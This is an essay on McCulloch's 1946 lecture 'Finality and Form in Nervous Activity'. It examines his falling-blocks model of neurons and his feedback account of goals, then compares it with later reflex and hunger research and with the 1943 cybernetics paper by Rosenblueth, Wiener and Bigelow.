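# Warren McCulloch on purpose in mechanisms: "Finality and Form in Nervous Activity"

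## The lecture and its model of the nerve cell

Warren McCulloch's *Finality and Form in Nervous Activity* is a lecture on how a nervous system can have ideas and pursue goals. "Finality" means being directed toward a goal. "Form" is a pattern of relations among events that a network of nerve cells can respond to again. McCulloch tries to derive both from the way nerve cells connect and signal. He starts with a toy model of wooden blocks that knock each other over, and explains a good deal with it before he discusses purpose.

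McCulloch (1898–1969) was an American neurophysiologist who had studied philosophy and psychology before he took a medical degree in 1927, with the aim, as he put it in *Recollections of the Many Sources of Cybernetics*, of learning enough physiology to understand how brains work. He did experiments on the cerebral cortex at Yale, went to the University of Illinois in 1941 to build up research in its psychiatry department, and moved to the Massachusetts Institute of Technology in 1952. (The archival biography in SNAC's *McCulloch, Warren S. (Warren Sturgis), 1898-* ends the Illinois years in 1948, but 1952 is McCulloch's own date.)

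McCulloch gave the lecture on 2 May 1946 at the American Museum of Natural History in New York, in the museum's James Arthur series on the evolution of the human brain. The list of lectures printed with Radinsky's *The Fossil Record of Primate Brain Evolution* (1979), a later lecture in the series, confirms the date. The publisher, Charles C. Thomas, shelved the text and brought it out only in 1952, as a book of 67 pages. McCulloch describes the delay in *What Is a Number, that a Man May Know It* (1960), where he also says that the mathematician Walter Pitts helped him write the lecture, and gets the name of the lecture series wrong. The MIT Press reprinted the text in 1965 in *Embodiments of Mind*, a collection of McCulloch's essays, where it is chapter 15 according to the contents list on Schweitzer Online. The 1952 book's bibliography runs to 1950, so McCulloch may have revised the text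 after giving the lecture.

McCulloch asks about both ideas and purposes in the lecture. He wants to know how impulses in nerve cells can amount to a claim about the world, and what in the wiring between the cells gives an animal one idea or another. He also wants to know how nervous activity can pursue ends, and how the structure of the nervous system makes choice possible. He thinks philosophers can state and solve such problems only in terms of anatomy and physiology.

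### The falling blocks

As a child McCulloch stood blocks on end and played with them as soldiers. A nerve cell, on his account, works much like one of those blocks. It sends a brief electrical impulse along its fiber to a junction with the next cell, the synapse, and it sends either a whole impulse or none. He matches the two point by point:

| What a block does | McCulloch's name for it in a nerve cell |
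|---|---|
| Falls all the way or does not fall at all | All-or-none impulse |
| Takes time to set up again | Refractory period |
| Falls only if the blow is strong enough | Threshold |
| Tips under a lighter blow, and falls if a second, equal blow lands while it is tipping | Latent addition |
| Falls some time after the blow | Synaptic delay |
| Falls when two others strike it together, although either alone would have failed | Spatial summation |
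| Never falls because one other block struck it twice | Lack of temporal summation |
| May fail to fell two others that, striking together, could fell it | Irreciprocity of conduction |
| Can fall against another's edge and so stop a third from felling it | Inhibition |
| Falls with energy stored when someone stood it up | Irritability |

The rule against striking twice follows from the timing. A tipped block rocks back upright and settles before anyone can stand up the fallen block that struck it and let it strike again. McCulloch and Pitts had reported the corresponding times for nerve cells in "A Logical Calculus of the Ideas Immanent in Nervous Activity" (1943). A cell adds up inputs that arrive within less than a quarter of a millisecond, while a signal needs more than half a millisecond to cross a synapse.

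Here the model is wrong about real nerve cells. An input causes a small, graded change in a cell's voltage, and whether the cell fires depends on the sum of all the excitatory and inhibitory changes, as *Neural vs Neuromorphic Interfaces* explains. Those changes last long enough for later ones to add to them. *Contribution of individual excitatory synapses on dendritic spines to electrical signaling* measured this at a single synapse. A laser repeatedly released the transmitter glutamate beside one spine, the tiny outgrowth on which the synapse sits, while a voltage-sensitive dye showed how the successive responses added up. The repetition is realistic, since nerve cells often fire in bursts. One synapse may never bring a large cell to its threshold, however often it is active, so in many cases McCulloch could still be right that one neighbor is not enough. But his reason, that the first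 input leaves no trace by the time the second arrives, is wrong.

Some cells do become more like the blocks as they mature. *Developmental emergence of sparse and structured synaptic connectivity*, a study of the CA3 region of the hippocampus, found that voltage changes die away faster in older animals. The study interprets this as a shift from summing inputs over time toward detecting coincident inputs, as a block does. The evidence on two inputs converging on one cell comes from six cases, so it is suggestive at best.

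In defense of their model, McCulloch and Pitts attributed the summation that physiologists had seen over longer intervals to the wiring between cells. They also proved that a net of simple cells can imitate a cell that sums over time. The early input passes through a side chain of extra cells, which delays it so that it arrives together with the late one. This defends the model's logic better than its anatomy, because several imaginary cells now stand in for one real cell.

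In the lecture McCulloch claims more than he needed to when he says that blocks never quite live up to the ideal but neurons do. In the late 1960s he described the same formal neurons as "deliberately as impoverished as possible" and said that real ones can do much more. In *Introduction to Embodiments of Mind by Warren S. McCulloch*, the mathematician Seymour Papert (1965) had already pointed out that once a cell is reduced to a rule for when it fires, one can prove things about nets of any size without first settling the biology of the cell. He adds that the 1943 paper begins by showing that its results do not depend on which of several kinds of formal neuron one picks. It seems better to base the lecture on this view, in which the blocks are deliberately simple parts to build with and describe real neurons poorly.

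### Signals as propositions

McCulloch had long wanted such a part. In the early 1920s he was looking for a "psychon", a smallest mental event that either happens or does not, happens only if its cause has happened, and combines with others into something more complicated. In 1929 it occurred to him that the all-or-none impulse of a nerve cell might be such an event. He met Pitts, then about seventeen, in 1941, and credits him with the mathematics that put their joint paper into proper form. The lecture uses the same logic as that paper but explains it with blocks.

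Three ways of placing the blocks do most of the work. Let each fall take one synaptic delay to produce the next.

- A and B each stand so that either can fell C. If C falls at time 2, then A or B, or both, fell at time 1.
- E and F must strike G together to fell it. If G falls at time 2, then E and F both fell at time 1.
- H can fell J, unless I falls against J's edge and holds it up. If J falls at time 2, then H fell and I did not fall at time 1.

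The inference in each case runs backward in time. A block falls only if something struck it, so its fall implies an earlier event. The fall of C implies only "A or B", not which of them struck it or how hard. Because implication is transitive (if C implies B and B implies A, then C implies A), one can follow a row of fallen blocks back to the first. In a nervous system the first members of the row are the sense organs, so an impulse deep in the brain implies something about earlier events at the eye or the skin.

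McCulloch calls a signal an "actual proposition" because it either happens or does not, as a proposition is either true or false, and because its happening implies something about what came before. He compares the nerve cell to a telegraph repeater, a relay that sends each signal on afresh. The incoming signal only triggers the outgoing one, whose energy comes from the relay itself. In his words, "The energy of proposing comes from the proposer, not from the proposed." The signal is therefore something the cell puts forward, rather than a push it passes along.

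The implication normally runs only backward, from C's fall to B's. If B's fall always felled C, one could also infer C's fall from B's, and if sense organs were related to the world in that way, we might know how much we were missing. They are not, so our nervous activity implies a world but doesn't show how much of it failed to set anything off. From the brain out toward the muscles, an impulse implies later impulses, but only if nothing intervenes. McCulloch thinks an intention is like this qualified implication.

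McCulloch claims that the three arrangements of blocks yield every "significant" function of events at one moment, meaning every combination whose truth depends on what happened. This is slightly too strong, because "neither E nor F fell" also depends on what happened, but a block cannot fall merely because nothing struck it. McCulloch notices that a conjunction of negations alone can never produce a signal, and sets the case aside. A cell that is always firing would fix this. If it drives a second cell that E and F can each inhibit, the second cell fires only when both are silent.

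No single threshold cell can compute "A or else B", which is true when exactly one of the two has fallen, because any cell that fires on one input will also fire on two. A small net can compute it with extra cells and an extra delay. In this net, A knocks down one block unless B prevents it, B knocks down another unless A prevents it, and either of those two blocks knocks down a third. McCulloch later counted the functions that a single threshold device can compute if its threshold may also be set so low that it fires without input. It can compute 14 of the 16 possible functions of two inputs, but only 104 of the 256 functions of three. He wrote that real neurons can compute all of them. The lecture therefore probably overestimates the number of cells needed for a given task, but a brain can still do any task that a net of blocks can do.

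Cells that fire spontaneously are a more serious problem, because the scheme assumes that a cell fires only when it receives input. If a cell can fire without input, its firing no longer implies that anything happened earlier. McCulloch recalled that no spontaneous activity of neurons was known during his hospital years in the late 1920s. Physiologists have since found a good deal of it. By 1960 he was working on nets whose cells sometimes misfire, and had proved that if every cell has just two inputs and is subject to small disturbances of threshold or connection, the net cannot compute any significant function without error. This restriction disappears when cells have more inputs. The reliability of a nervous proposition then depends on the net as a whole, and the lecture's inference from one impulse to its cause becomes probabilistic.

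### Memory, learning and form

In a net without closed circuits, no path returns a signal to where it began. An impulse in such a net can refer to an event a fixed number of delays ago, or to a short sequence of events if the paths differ in length, but to nothing older than the time a signal takes to travel the longest path. Once the signal has left the net, no trace of it remains. McCulloch compares this to television, which turns patterns in space into patterns in time and back again without storing either.

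If the blocks stand in a ring and one is knocked over, the falling goes round until the last block lands on the first. If somebody set up each block as soon as it fell, the falling would go round forever. An impulse that keeps circling in this way is a kind of memory. It implies that an event of a certain sort happened at some time, but not when it happened. McCulloch later wrote this as (∃x)(ψx), "there was some x such that x was ψ". With negation, which inhibition supplies, one can also express "every x is ψ" by denying that there was an x that was not ψ.

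McCulloch offers after-images and the dizziness that follows spinning as examples of such circling activity. The second example had some physiological support, since the neuroanatomist Rafael Lorente de Nó had shown that closed loops matter in vestibular nystagmus, the jerking of the eyes that goes with disturbed balance. Powers (2020), in *The Cybernetic Origins of Life*, traces McCulloch's interest in loops to the patients with Parkinson's disease whom he saw at Bellevue Hospital in New York. McCulloch also hoped that loops would explain pain that persists after a limb is amputated. These cases are reasons to suspect that impulses circulate, but they do not yet show that circulating impulses store memories.

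McCulloch argues that a ring cannot account for all memory, because most of the nervous system comes to rest in deep sleep, yet we remember on waking. Something in the net itself must have changed. He proposes that if block C is falling just when something else fells R, and C could not quite have felled R, then C should be reset so that next time it can. In terms of nerve cells, a cell that fires while something else is firing a second cell gains the power to fire that second cell. McCulloch likens this to the growth with use that the anatomist Santiago Ramón y Cajal had expected of neurons. He admits that the anatomical evidence is missing and calls his proposal "the best guess that we can make today".

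The rule gives a simple model of Pavlov's conditioning. Let U be a cell that fires at the sight of food, C a cell that fires at the sound of a bell, and R a cell that starts the response. At first only U can fire R, but after U and C have fired together, C can fire R by itself. R's firing, which used to imply that U had fired, now implies only that U or C had. This is a crude theory of learning, because one pairing is enough to form a connection and the rule has no way to weaken it, whereas conditioning usually takes repeated pairings and fades when they stop.

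McCulloch then shows that a theorist need not treat altered connections separately. Suppose that the joint firing of U and C starts an impulse round a ring, and that on each round the ring sends an impulse to R. Whenever C fires again, its impulse combines with one from the ring and fires R. The behavior is the same as if the synapse had grown. One can therefore calculate as though the nervous system were "an unalterable net of unalterable neurons". He and Pitts had said in 1943 that they did not mean this equivalence as a factual explanation, and the argument from sleep shows why that caveat was necessary. Marks on paper can also do the ring's job from outside the nervous system, and at any length. A person who writes something down and reads it later needs no new ring to carry it.

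McCulloch uses his account of learning to explain what a form is. An impulse is an event that happens once. An experimenter testing whether an animal has learned must present the stimulus again, but strictly speaking this is impossible, because every presentation is a new set of events at the sense organs. The arrangement of those events can recur, however. McCulloch calls this arrangement a figure, form, idea or universal, using the terms interchangeably, and says it "is but the relation of component events". When no events are so related, the form is not occurring anywhere, but the net still has the connections to produce a new impulse in the same cell when the form recurs. McCulloch describes this lasting possibility of response by saying that the net embodies an idea.

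The definition is easy to meet. Block G, which falls only when E and F strike it together, embodies the idea of E and F at once. A net for recognizing a tune would need many more cells and some way of retaining the earlier notes, but it would embody the tune in the same sense. McCulloch concedes later in the lecture that he has been making nets to fit the facts. This method shows that a net can embody a given idea, but it leaves open how a brain would come to have that net.

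## How closed circuits give rise to goals

McCulloch explains goals by making one small change to the ring of blocks that serves as a memory. In the memory ring, the last block lands on the first and knocks it down again. In the changed ring, the last block falls against the edge of the first and props it up, so the fall travels all the way round and then prevents the first block from falling again. McCulloch says physiologists had found paths like this, some inside the central nervous system and others passing through it, which stop the process that sets them off. The memory ring is also a closed circuit, but in McCulloch's account only circuits that work against their own cause have goals.

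### Reflexes

A block is either up or down, so the ring can only permit a fall or prevent it. In the body, the same pattern regulates quantities that vary by degrees, such as the length of a muscle. In the stretch reflex, a load lengthens a muscle, and receptors inside it called muscle spindles send impulses to the spinal cord. There the impulses cross a single synapse to the motor neurons, which make the muscle contract. As the muscle shortens, the spindles fire less and the reflex weakens. McCulloch says the muscle soon returns to nearly its old length, which helps keep the body in one position.

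The control of blood pressure works the same way. When the pressure rises, receptors send more impulses to the central nervous system, and the system sends impulses along other nerves to slow the heart. The pressure then falls, and so does the signal from the receptors. Other reflexes keep oxygen and carbon dioxide in the blood nearly constant by changing the rate and depth of breathing. McCulloch had studied blood sugar for years and expected a similar circuit there, but he had not found its receptors.

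McCulloch uses the word "reflex" in what he takes to be its original sense. He says French physiologists coined *réflexe* about a century earlier for an action that starts in some part of the body, travels to the central nervous system and returns to the same part, where it stops or reverses whatever started it.

The goal of such a circuit is the state to which it returns the system, such as a certain muscle length or blood pressure. The difference between that state and the present one drives the reflex at any moment, so no future event has to act on the present. The muscle contracts because it is too long now. If the load is too heavy for the muscle to return to its old length, the same impulses still travel along the same nerves, so the recovery can't be their cause.

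McCulloch and Pitts write in *A Recapitulation of the Theory with a Forecast of Several Extensions* (1948), "The future does not operate to alter the present." They compare a goal in this sense to potential energy, which helps a physicist describe where a system will go but does not push anything. An egg develops into a certain kind of bird through processes in the egg, and the future bird has no part in them.

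### Lag, gain and oscillation

A correction always arrives late because impulses take time to travel and to cross synapses, and the muscle or the heart then takes time to respond. *Interactions between stretch and startle reflexes*, a 2015 review, puts the human arm's first muscular response to a rapid stretch at about 20 milliseconds. A second response, which seems to involve the cerebral cortex, begins at 50–60 milliseconds, and the fastest voluntary response to a smaller stimulus of the same type begins at 90–100 milliseconds.

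Whether the delay does any harm depends on the gain, which is the size of the signal that comes back round the circuit divided by the size of the disturbance that started it. The lecture defines gain as the ratio of the "return" to the change that caused it. The 1948 paper makes clear that the "return" is the disturbance itself after its trip round the circuit (though it inverts the ratio, as its remarks about large and small gains show). A reader could easily take "return" to mean how far the system has recovered, and would then wrongly conclude that a gain of one is a perfect correction.

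To use an example that is not in the lecture, suppose a single knock produces a disturbance of 10, and each trip around the circuit reverses the disturbance and multiplies it by the gain.

| Gain | At the start | After 1 trip | After 2 trips | After 3 trips |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 10 | −5 | 2.5 | −1.25 |
| 1 | 10 | −10 | 10 | −10 |
| 1.5 | 10 | −15 | 22.5 | −33.75 |

With a gain of 0.5, the disturbance dies away. With a gain of 1, it swings back and forth forever. With a gain of 1.5, each correction creates a larger disturbance than the one it corrects, so the swings grow. In a real circuit they stop growing at some physical limit, such as how hard a muscle can pull. The gain then falls to 1, and the oscillation continues at that size unless it has already destroyed the system.

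A full oscillation in this example takes two trips around the circuit, from 10 to −10 and back to 10. But McCulloch says that in the simplest case a circuit's natural period, the time it takes to complete one oscillation when left to itself, is the sum of its lags, or the time of one trip. That would be right if the signal came back unreversed. If the circuit only delays and reverses the signal, the period is twice as long.

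The timing also explains the 1948 paper's remark that the disease of every negative feedback is that it stops being negative. If a muscle lengthens and shortens once in the time a signal takes to go around the circuit twice, the correction for a stretch arrives when the muscle is already too short, and the correction shortens it further.

If a steady load would stretch the muscle by 10 without any reflex, and the circuit has gain G for slow changes, then the remaining stretch e satisfies e = 10 − Ge, so e = 10/(1 + G). A gain of 0.5 leaves a stretch of about 6.7, and a gain of 9 leaves a stretch of 1. So a good regulator needs a high gain for slow changes and a gain below one at the frequency where its corrections arrive half a swing late. It can have both because gain varies with frequency, as McCulloch points out. McCulloch and Pitts are too strict when they say that feedback regulates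 only if its gain is below one. The lecture has the better version, in which trouble starts when the gain exceeds one at the natural frequency.

McCulloch's example of such trouble is the leg that bounces when one sits in certain positions. He says that putting weight on the muscle can raise the gain at the natural period above one, so that the stretch reflex produces repeated contractions. Later experiments on healthy joints support him. *Limitations of Somatosensory Feedback in Control of Posture and Movement* shows an elbow that oscillated spontaneously while the person pulled hard against a spring, and a thumb that trembled when it carried an added mass and pressed against a weak spring. McCulloch also thinks that breathing, chewing, walking, running and even eating and sleeping are paced this way, but he gives no evidence for this.

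### Moving the target

A circuit that could restore only one fixed state would be of little use for doing anything new. McCulloch uses a thermostat to illustrate how that state can be changed. Turning the dial changes the temperature at which the heating switches off, but the circuit otherwise works as before. Similarly, impulses from elsewhere in the nervous system can change the state a reflex restores by exciting or inhibiting neurons in its path.

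McCulloch's largest example is moving a hand to a new place. Some muscles contract to start the hand moving. A circuit "shadows" this contraction by contracting the opposing muscles, which stops the hand at the chosen place. If injury breaks the circuit, the hand keeps falling short or overshooting.

Experiments have since shown that people's reflexes depend on what they are about to do. *Neural Control of Muscle Length and Tension*, a review of this field, includes records from experiments in which an apparatus suddenly stretched people's thumbs. The muscle's response depended on whether the experimenters had told them to hold steady, relax or pull as hard as they could. In *Goal-dependent tuning of muscle spindle receptors during movement preparation* (2021), people held a robotic handle while one of two targets lit up. Before they could reach for it, the robot pushed the hand toward the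 target or away from it. The strength of the stretch reflex varied with the target, even when the push moved the hand by the same amount. These results support McCulloch's idea that other parts of the nervous system adjust a reflex, though a change in strength is a change in gain and need not alter the reflex's own target.

### The cat and the mouse

Prediction compensates for the lag. A cat that jumped at the mouse's current position would land where the mouse used to be, so the cat jumps to where the mouse will be when the cat lands. McCulloch uses the filters that engineers had built for anti-aircraft guns to explain why the future seems to guide the present in such cases. Such a filter uses a plane's recent track to make the best estimate of where it will be when the shell arrives. According to the 1948 paper, the mathematician Norbert Wiener had shown that there is a best possible prediction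 and how to make it.

The engineer designs the filter from the statistics of many past tracks. Likewise, the cat jumps to where most mice would usually be. If a particular mouse stops or turns, the cat misses, even though the causes of the jump were the same as in a successful one. McCulloch argues that the cat's nervous system has come to embody the usual way mice flee, and that this works well enough over many tries to keep cats alive. He concedes that too little was known about brains to identify such a filter in one. The example therefore shows that a mechanism could act on a forecast without any influence from the future, but not how a cat's brain makes the forecast.

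### Three routes

McCulloch sorts closed circuits by where they run. Some lie wholly within the nervous system, and he calls their functions "at present ill-defined". Others, including most of our reflexes, pass through another part of the body. The rest, which are our appetites and purposes, leave the body through the muscles, cross the outside world and come back through the senses.

His example of an appetite is what makes the same cat hunt. He makes what he calls the simplest assumption, that impulses from an empty stomach start the cat looking for mice. When the cat catches and eats one, its stomach fills and the impulses stop. This circuit has the same pattern as the stretch reflex, but the stomach takes the place of the spindles, and the path is much longer because it passes outside the cat's body and includes the mouse.

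McCulloch claims that the three routes together cover every action that has a goal. The classification is fairly loose. In 1948 McCulloch and Pitts divided the circuits differently, into those that hold an internal quantity constant, those with a target that something outside the circuit can reset, and those that pass through the outside world, and they called such distinctions "a bit arbitrary". The circuit that guides a hand to a cup would fit both of the last two groups.

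### Does the stretch reflex hold a muscle at one length?

In 1953 the physiologist P. A. Merton turned an idea much like McCulloch's resettable reflex into a detailed hypothesis about movement. The hypothesis depends on small muscle fibers inside the spindles. Granit (1968), in *The Functional Role of the Muscle Spindle's Primary End Organs*, describes how a separate set of nerves, the gamma fibers, makes these small fibers contract and so stretches the sense organ between them. The spindle then fires as if the whole muscle had become too long. Merton proposed that the brain can start a movement in this way. The stretch reflex would shorten the main muscle until it caught up with its spindles, then keep it at the new length whatever the load.

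The circuit needs a high gain for this to work, because otherwise a heavier load will leave the muscle longer. In the 1960s the physiologist Matthews doubted that the gain was high enough. Granit answered with recordings from single motor neurons in anesthetized cats. Weak stimulation of the gamma fibers raised the voltage of a motor neuron by about 11 millivolts. Each millivolt adds about 2.28 impulses per second in a cell that is already firing, so the total increase is about 25 impulses per second. A postural muscle in the cat's leg normally uses about that many, and Granit concluded that the circuit was very powerful.

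However, the calculation covers only part of the circuit. It shows that spindles can drive motor neurons strongly. The gain of the whole circuit also depends on how far the motor neurons' impulses shorten a loaded muscle and how much that shortening reduces the spindles' firing.

Measurements of the complete response support Matthews. *Neural Control of Muscle Length and Tension* reports that when the load on a muscle increases, the muscle lengthens until its force, including the force the reflex adds, balances the new load. It comes to rest noticeably longer than before. When people had agreed not to resist a change in load, they let the arm give way like a spring. The muscle can return to its old length, but this takes a further command, which appears later as an ordinary reaction.

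More recent evidence comes from the Kohnstamm phenomenon, in which an arm pushed outward against a wall for half a minute may rise by itself once relaxed. De Havas, Ito and colleagues (2018), in *Low Gain Servo Control During the Kohnstamm Phenomenon Reveals Dissociation*, produced a horizontal version of the movement, so that gravity would not confuse the result, and had a motor push gently with or against the moving arm. In the 15 people they analyzed, resistance increased the muscle's activity and assistance reduced it, as expected from negative feedback. But relative to the muscle's existing activity, the response was smaller than in voluntary movements of the same speed. They conclude that a central command drives the movement and that feedback with a low gain adjusts it. They had excluded six other people because the same gentle push stopped their arms, which also suggests a weak correction.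 An unusual aftereffect is not the best guide to normal posture, but the result agrees with the work on loads.

One proposal is that the stretch reflex regulates a muscle's stiffness, the extra force it develops for each unit of stretch, rather than holding its length constant. Without its reflex, an active muscle in a cat's leg at first resists a stretch and then partly gives way. The reflex compensates for this, so the muscle behaves more like a spring. Evidence supports this proposal for steady postures, but in some rhythmic movements reflexes make stiffness vary more. Lan and He (2012), in *Fusimotor control of spindle sensitivity regulates central and peripheral coding*, say that problems with the length hypothesis led researchers to study movements that the brain programs.

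McCulloch's general claim still holds, since a signal does go round a closed circuit and oppose the stretch that caused it, but he chose the wrong goal for the circuit. He assumed that the type of receptor determines the goal, so a circuit with length receptors would restore length. The stretch reflex has such receptors and still lets the length change. Even calling them length receptors may be too simple. *Human muscle spindles are wired to function as controllable signal-processing devices* (2022) disputes the common view that gamma fibers only keep the spindles taut enough to keep measuring. If the nervous system can change what a receptor responds to, one has to find a circuit's goal by disturbing the circuit and seeing what it restores.

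### Does a full stomach end hunger?

The modern counterpart of the cat's empty stomach is a small group of cells in the hypothalamus, the AgRP neurons. They become more active as an animal goes without food. Stimulating them makes a well-fed mouse eat voraciously, and in most experiments silencing or destroying them makes mice eat less or stop eating. *Hunger neurons drive feeding through a sustained, positive reinforcement signal* (2016) describes the older theory of how they work, which matches McCulloch's circuit except that blood hormones take the place of the stomach. Hunger changes hormone levels in the blood, the hormones excite the neurons, and the animal looks for food and eats until the hormones return to their previous levels and the neurons fall quiet.

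Recordings published in 2015 contradicted the theory. In *Arcuate hypothalamic AgRP and putative POMC neurons show opposite changes in spiking*, hungry mice licked a spout for liquid food. The experimenters varied the delay between placing the spout and providing the food to separate the effect of expecting food from the effect of eating it. The firing of AgRP neurons fell steeply over 45 minutes of feeding, as McCulloch would have predicted, but the fall can begin surprisingly early. Knight and coworkers, whose recordings are described in the review *Sense of Smell as the Central Driver of Pavlovian Appetite Behavior*, found that detecting food is enough to reset these neurons. Their firing drops within seconds of the animal seeing or smelling food, often before the first bite, and stays lower through the meal.

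A mouse's hunger neurons fall quiet when it smells food, but the mouse still eats. *Sustained NPY signaling enables AgRP neurons to drive feeding* (2019) attributes this to neuropeptide Y, a chemical messenger that the neurons release and whose effect outlasts their firing. If hunger worked as McCulloch assumed, the mouse would lose interest in food once the neurons went quiet, and it would starve. The study still describes a negative feedback loop between the need for energy and feeding, but the loop includes something McCulloch left out, a lasting effect of earlier hunger that keeps the animal eating through the meal.

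The early drop makes more sense as a forecast, like the cat's jump. According to *Ghrelin signalling in AgRP neurons links metabolic state to the sensory regulation* (2023), its size depends on how much energy the animal needs and how many calories the food offers. When the animal eats, signals from the gut update the value that the neurons attach to the sight or smell of that food. *A food-sensitive olfactory circuit drives anticipatory satiety* (2025) traces part of the forecast to a pathway from the nose that makes mice feel full before they eat.

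So there is still a closed circuit through the outside world, and its later part, through the gut, now corrects the forecasts as well as ending the hunger. It is harder to say what the goal is on McCulloch's account, in which a goal-directed circuit stops or reverses the process that set it going. If we looked only at the AgRP neurons, smelling food would do that, so the mouse's goal would be to smell food. We have to follow the circuit through the whole meal, and over many meals, to reach the sensible answer that the mouse's goal is to get energy.

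## Is negative feedback the same as purpose?

Three years before McCulloch's lecture, the physiologist Arturo Rosenblueth, the mathematician Norbert Wiener and the engineer Julian Bigelow tied purpose to negative feedback, in which the returning signal reduces the change that caused it, in *Behavior, Purpose and Teleology* (1943). According to Pickering, in *The Birth of Cybernetics*, their seven-page paper grew out of Wiener and Bigelow's wartime attempt to build a predictor for anti-aircraft guns. The device was not a success, but it led Wiener to think of purposeful behavior as closing the gap between a present state and an intended one. Philosophers soon attacked the paper, and some of their objections also apply to McCulloch.

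### Purpose seen from outside

Rosenblueth and colleagues study an object by its output, the changes it produces in its surroundings, and its input, the outside events that change it. They ignore how it works inside. They define behavior as any change of an object relative to its surroundings. They divide behavior in two, then divide one of the halves, and continue this way until they have made four divisions.

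| Question | If yes | If no |
|---|---|---|
| Does the object supply the energy for what it does? | Active | Passive: a thrown object, a soaring bird |
| Can one interpret the behavior as directed to a goal? | Purposeful: a torpedo that seeks its target | Purposeless: a roulette wheel, a clock |
| Do signals from the goal guide the behavior while it goes on? | Teleological: a machine that steers toward a moving light | Non-teleological: a frog's strike at a fly |
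| Does the behavior anticipate where the goal will be? | Predictive: a cat chasing a mouse | Non-predictive: an amoeba following a source |

"Behavior, Purpose and Teleology" divides predictive behavior into orders. A cat chasing a mouse has to foresee only the mouse's path, while someone throwing a stone at a moving target has to foresee the paths of both the target and the stone. Shooting with a sling or a bow requires a still higher order of prediction, which, according to the paper, is probably beyond a rat or a dog.

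They define a goal as a final condition in which the object reaches "a definite correlation in time or in space" with another object or event. A clock moves in an orderly way but not toward any such condition. A gun may serve somebody's purpose, but people can also fire it at random, so reaching a goal is not part of how it works.

They admit that the definition is vague, since it depends on how an observer may interpret the behavior. They defend it by calling the purpose of a voluntary act "a physiological fact". Someone who decides to drink from a glass, they argue, chooses the goal, and the muscles follow automatically. This argument fits badly with their method, which ignores inner experience. People know that they mean to drink before they see their arm move, so the best evidence for purpose comes from that experience.

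Rosenblueth, Wiener and Bigelow's account of feedback is clearer. Like McCulloch, they describe corrections that overshoot further each time, such as those of a machine that chases a moving light and misses it. They compare the machine to a patient with damage to the cerebellum, at the back of the brain. As the patient lifts a glass of water to the mouth, the hand swings more and more widely, and the water spills. The three authors suggest that the cerebellum's main function is to control the feedback in purposeful movement.

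"Behavior, Purpose and Teleology" reserves the word "teleology" for purposeful behavior that is controlled by the remaining difference between the current state and the goal. The paper argues that scientists rejected teleology because its older definition implied a cause that came after its effect, and that they unfortunately discarded purpose along with it.

### The frog's strike

The frog's strike is hard to fit into this scheme. It is so fast that signals from the eye could hardly reach the muscles in time to change it, so Rosenblueth and colleagues class it as purposeful behavior without feedback. But in the same passage they write, "All purposeful behavior may be considered to require negative feed-back," explaining that some signals from the goal must direct the behavior at some time.

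Nahas (2025), in *Organisms as Agents*, suggests that Rosenblueth, Wiener and Bigelow use "feedback" in two senses. A signal from the fly starts a frog's strike, which would be enough for purpose, whereas teleological behavior needs signals that keep correcting the movement. This is probably what they had in mind, but it stretches the term a long way, because a signal that merely starts a movement is ordinary input and doesn't measure the movement's error. The suggestion also doesn't cover another of their examples, a machine set to hit a light that it cannot sense. That machine receives no signal from its goal, which only the person who aimed it could see.

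McCulloch can deal with the frog more easily because he does not need feedback within the strike. On his account of appetite, an empty stomach starts the hunt and a full one ends it. A single strike is one part of this longer circuit, during which no feedback arrives, as in the cat's jump once it has left the ground. If the frog misses, it is still hungry and can strike again. The machine that cannot sense light has no such circuit, so he would have to say that it has no goal of its own, which seems right.

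### What McCulloch took from the paper

McCulloch names none of the three men in the lecture. Near the beginning, he says that he owes its contents largely to people then living, but that he will omit their names because he wants to give an elementary argument instead of a rigorous treatment of their observations. He then credits the work of only two contemporaries by name, Pitts and the psychologist Heinrich Klüver. The bibliography of the 1952 book has ten entries, six of them by McCulloch alone or with others, and does not include the 1943 paper.

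McCulloch credited Rosenblueth, Wiener and Bigelow more openly elsewhere. In a 1948 paper, which McCulloch later listed as his alone, he and Pitts credited the three with heralding the discussions of the day, and said they had concluded that negative feedback controls "purposeful, or teleological, behavior". This summary leaves out the frog because it equates purposeful behavior with teleological behavior, which the three had treated in 1943 as only one kind of purposeful behavior. In September 1952, in *Toward Some Circuitry of Ethical Robots*, McCulloch again credited them with the principle and applied it to machines that play chess.

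In his recollections from the late 1960s, McCulloch says that someone presented the substance of the paper at a Josiah Macy Foundation meeting in New York in 1942. He credits Bigelow with what he considers the central idea of cybernetics, the study of control and communication that grew from this work. The idea is that only information has to return around the circuit. A pilot, for example, needs to know the outcome of the last movement of the controls, but it does not matter what physical thing carries that information.

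So McCulloch certainly knew the paper's ideas, but he did not need it to learn about feedback. He had been interested in closed loops since his hospital years. At Illinois, the electrical engineer Craig Goodwin had shown him James Clerk Maxwell's paper on governors, which keep an engine at a steady speed, and had helped him think through how feedback goes wrong. In the lecture, he more likely drew on Rosenblueth, Wiener and Bigelow for the step from feedback to purpose.

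### Two definitions of a goal

In both accounts, the difference between where a system is and where it is going drives its behavior, and a correction can turn into an oscillation. Both use the example of a cat that heads for the mouse's future position. The patient who spills the water also has a counterpart in the lecture, a person whose hand keeps overshooting when injury has broken a circuit.

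In the 1943 paper, Rosenblueth and colleagues contrast their method with a "functional" one that studies an object's internal organization. McCulloch's lecture is a functional study in that sense, so it supplies what the paper leaves out. Rosenblueth and colleagues also say that purpose as they define it is independent of causality. Nahas considers several readings of this odd remark and prefers one on which purpose belongs to the study of behavior and causes to the study of mechanisms. McCulloch does not separate them this way. He identifies the impulses that cause the muscle to shorten and calls the length they restore a goal.

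The two definitions also pick out different goals. When a reflex lowers an animal's blood pressure, the animal does not come into any particular relation with another object or event, so it is hard to see what the goal could be under the 1943 definition. Under McCulloch's, the goal is the normal pressure. The torpedo's steering circuit keeps returning it to a course toward the ship, so under McCulloch's definition its goal is to be on course. The explosion, which is what anyone would call the goal, does not count under his definition because it does not restore anything.

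McCulloch later seems to have moved toward the other definition. In 1952 he wrote that an appetite works by error from "some target, or goal, in the environment". That makes the cat's goal a mouse, whereas the circuit in the lecture returns the cat to a full stomach, which can be its goal even when there is no mouse.

### Compass needles, marbles and stars

In *Comments on a Mechanistic Conception of Purposefulness* (1950), the philosopher Richard Taylor attacks almost every step of the 1943 paper. He points out that an object standing still would count as "behaving" if the things around it moved, and that the 1943 paper's definition of a goal depends on the word "correlation", which it never explains.

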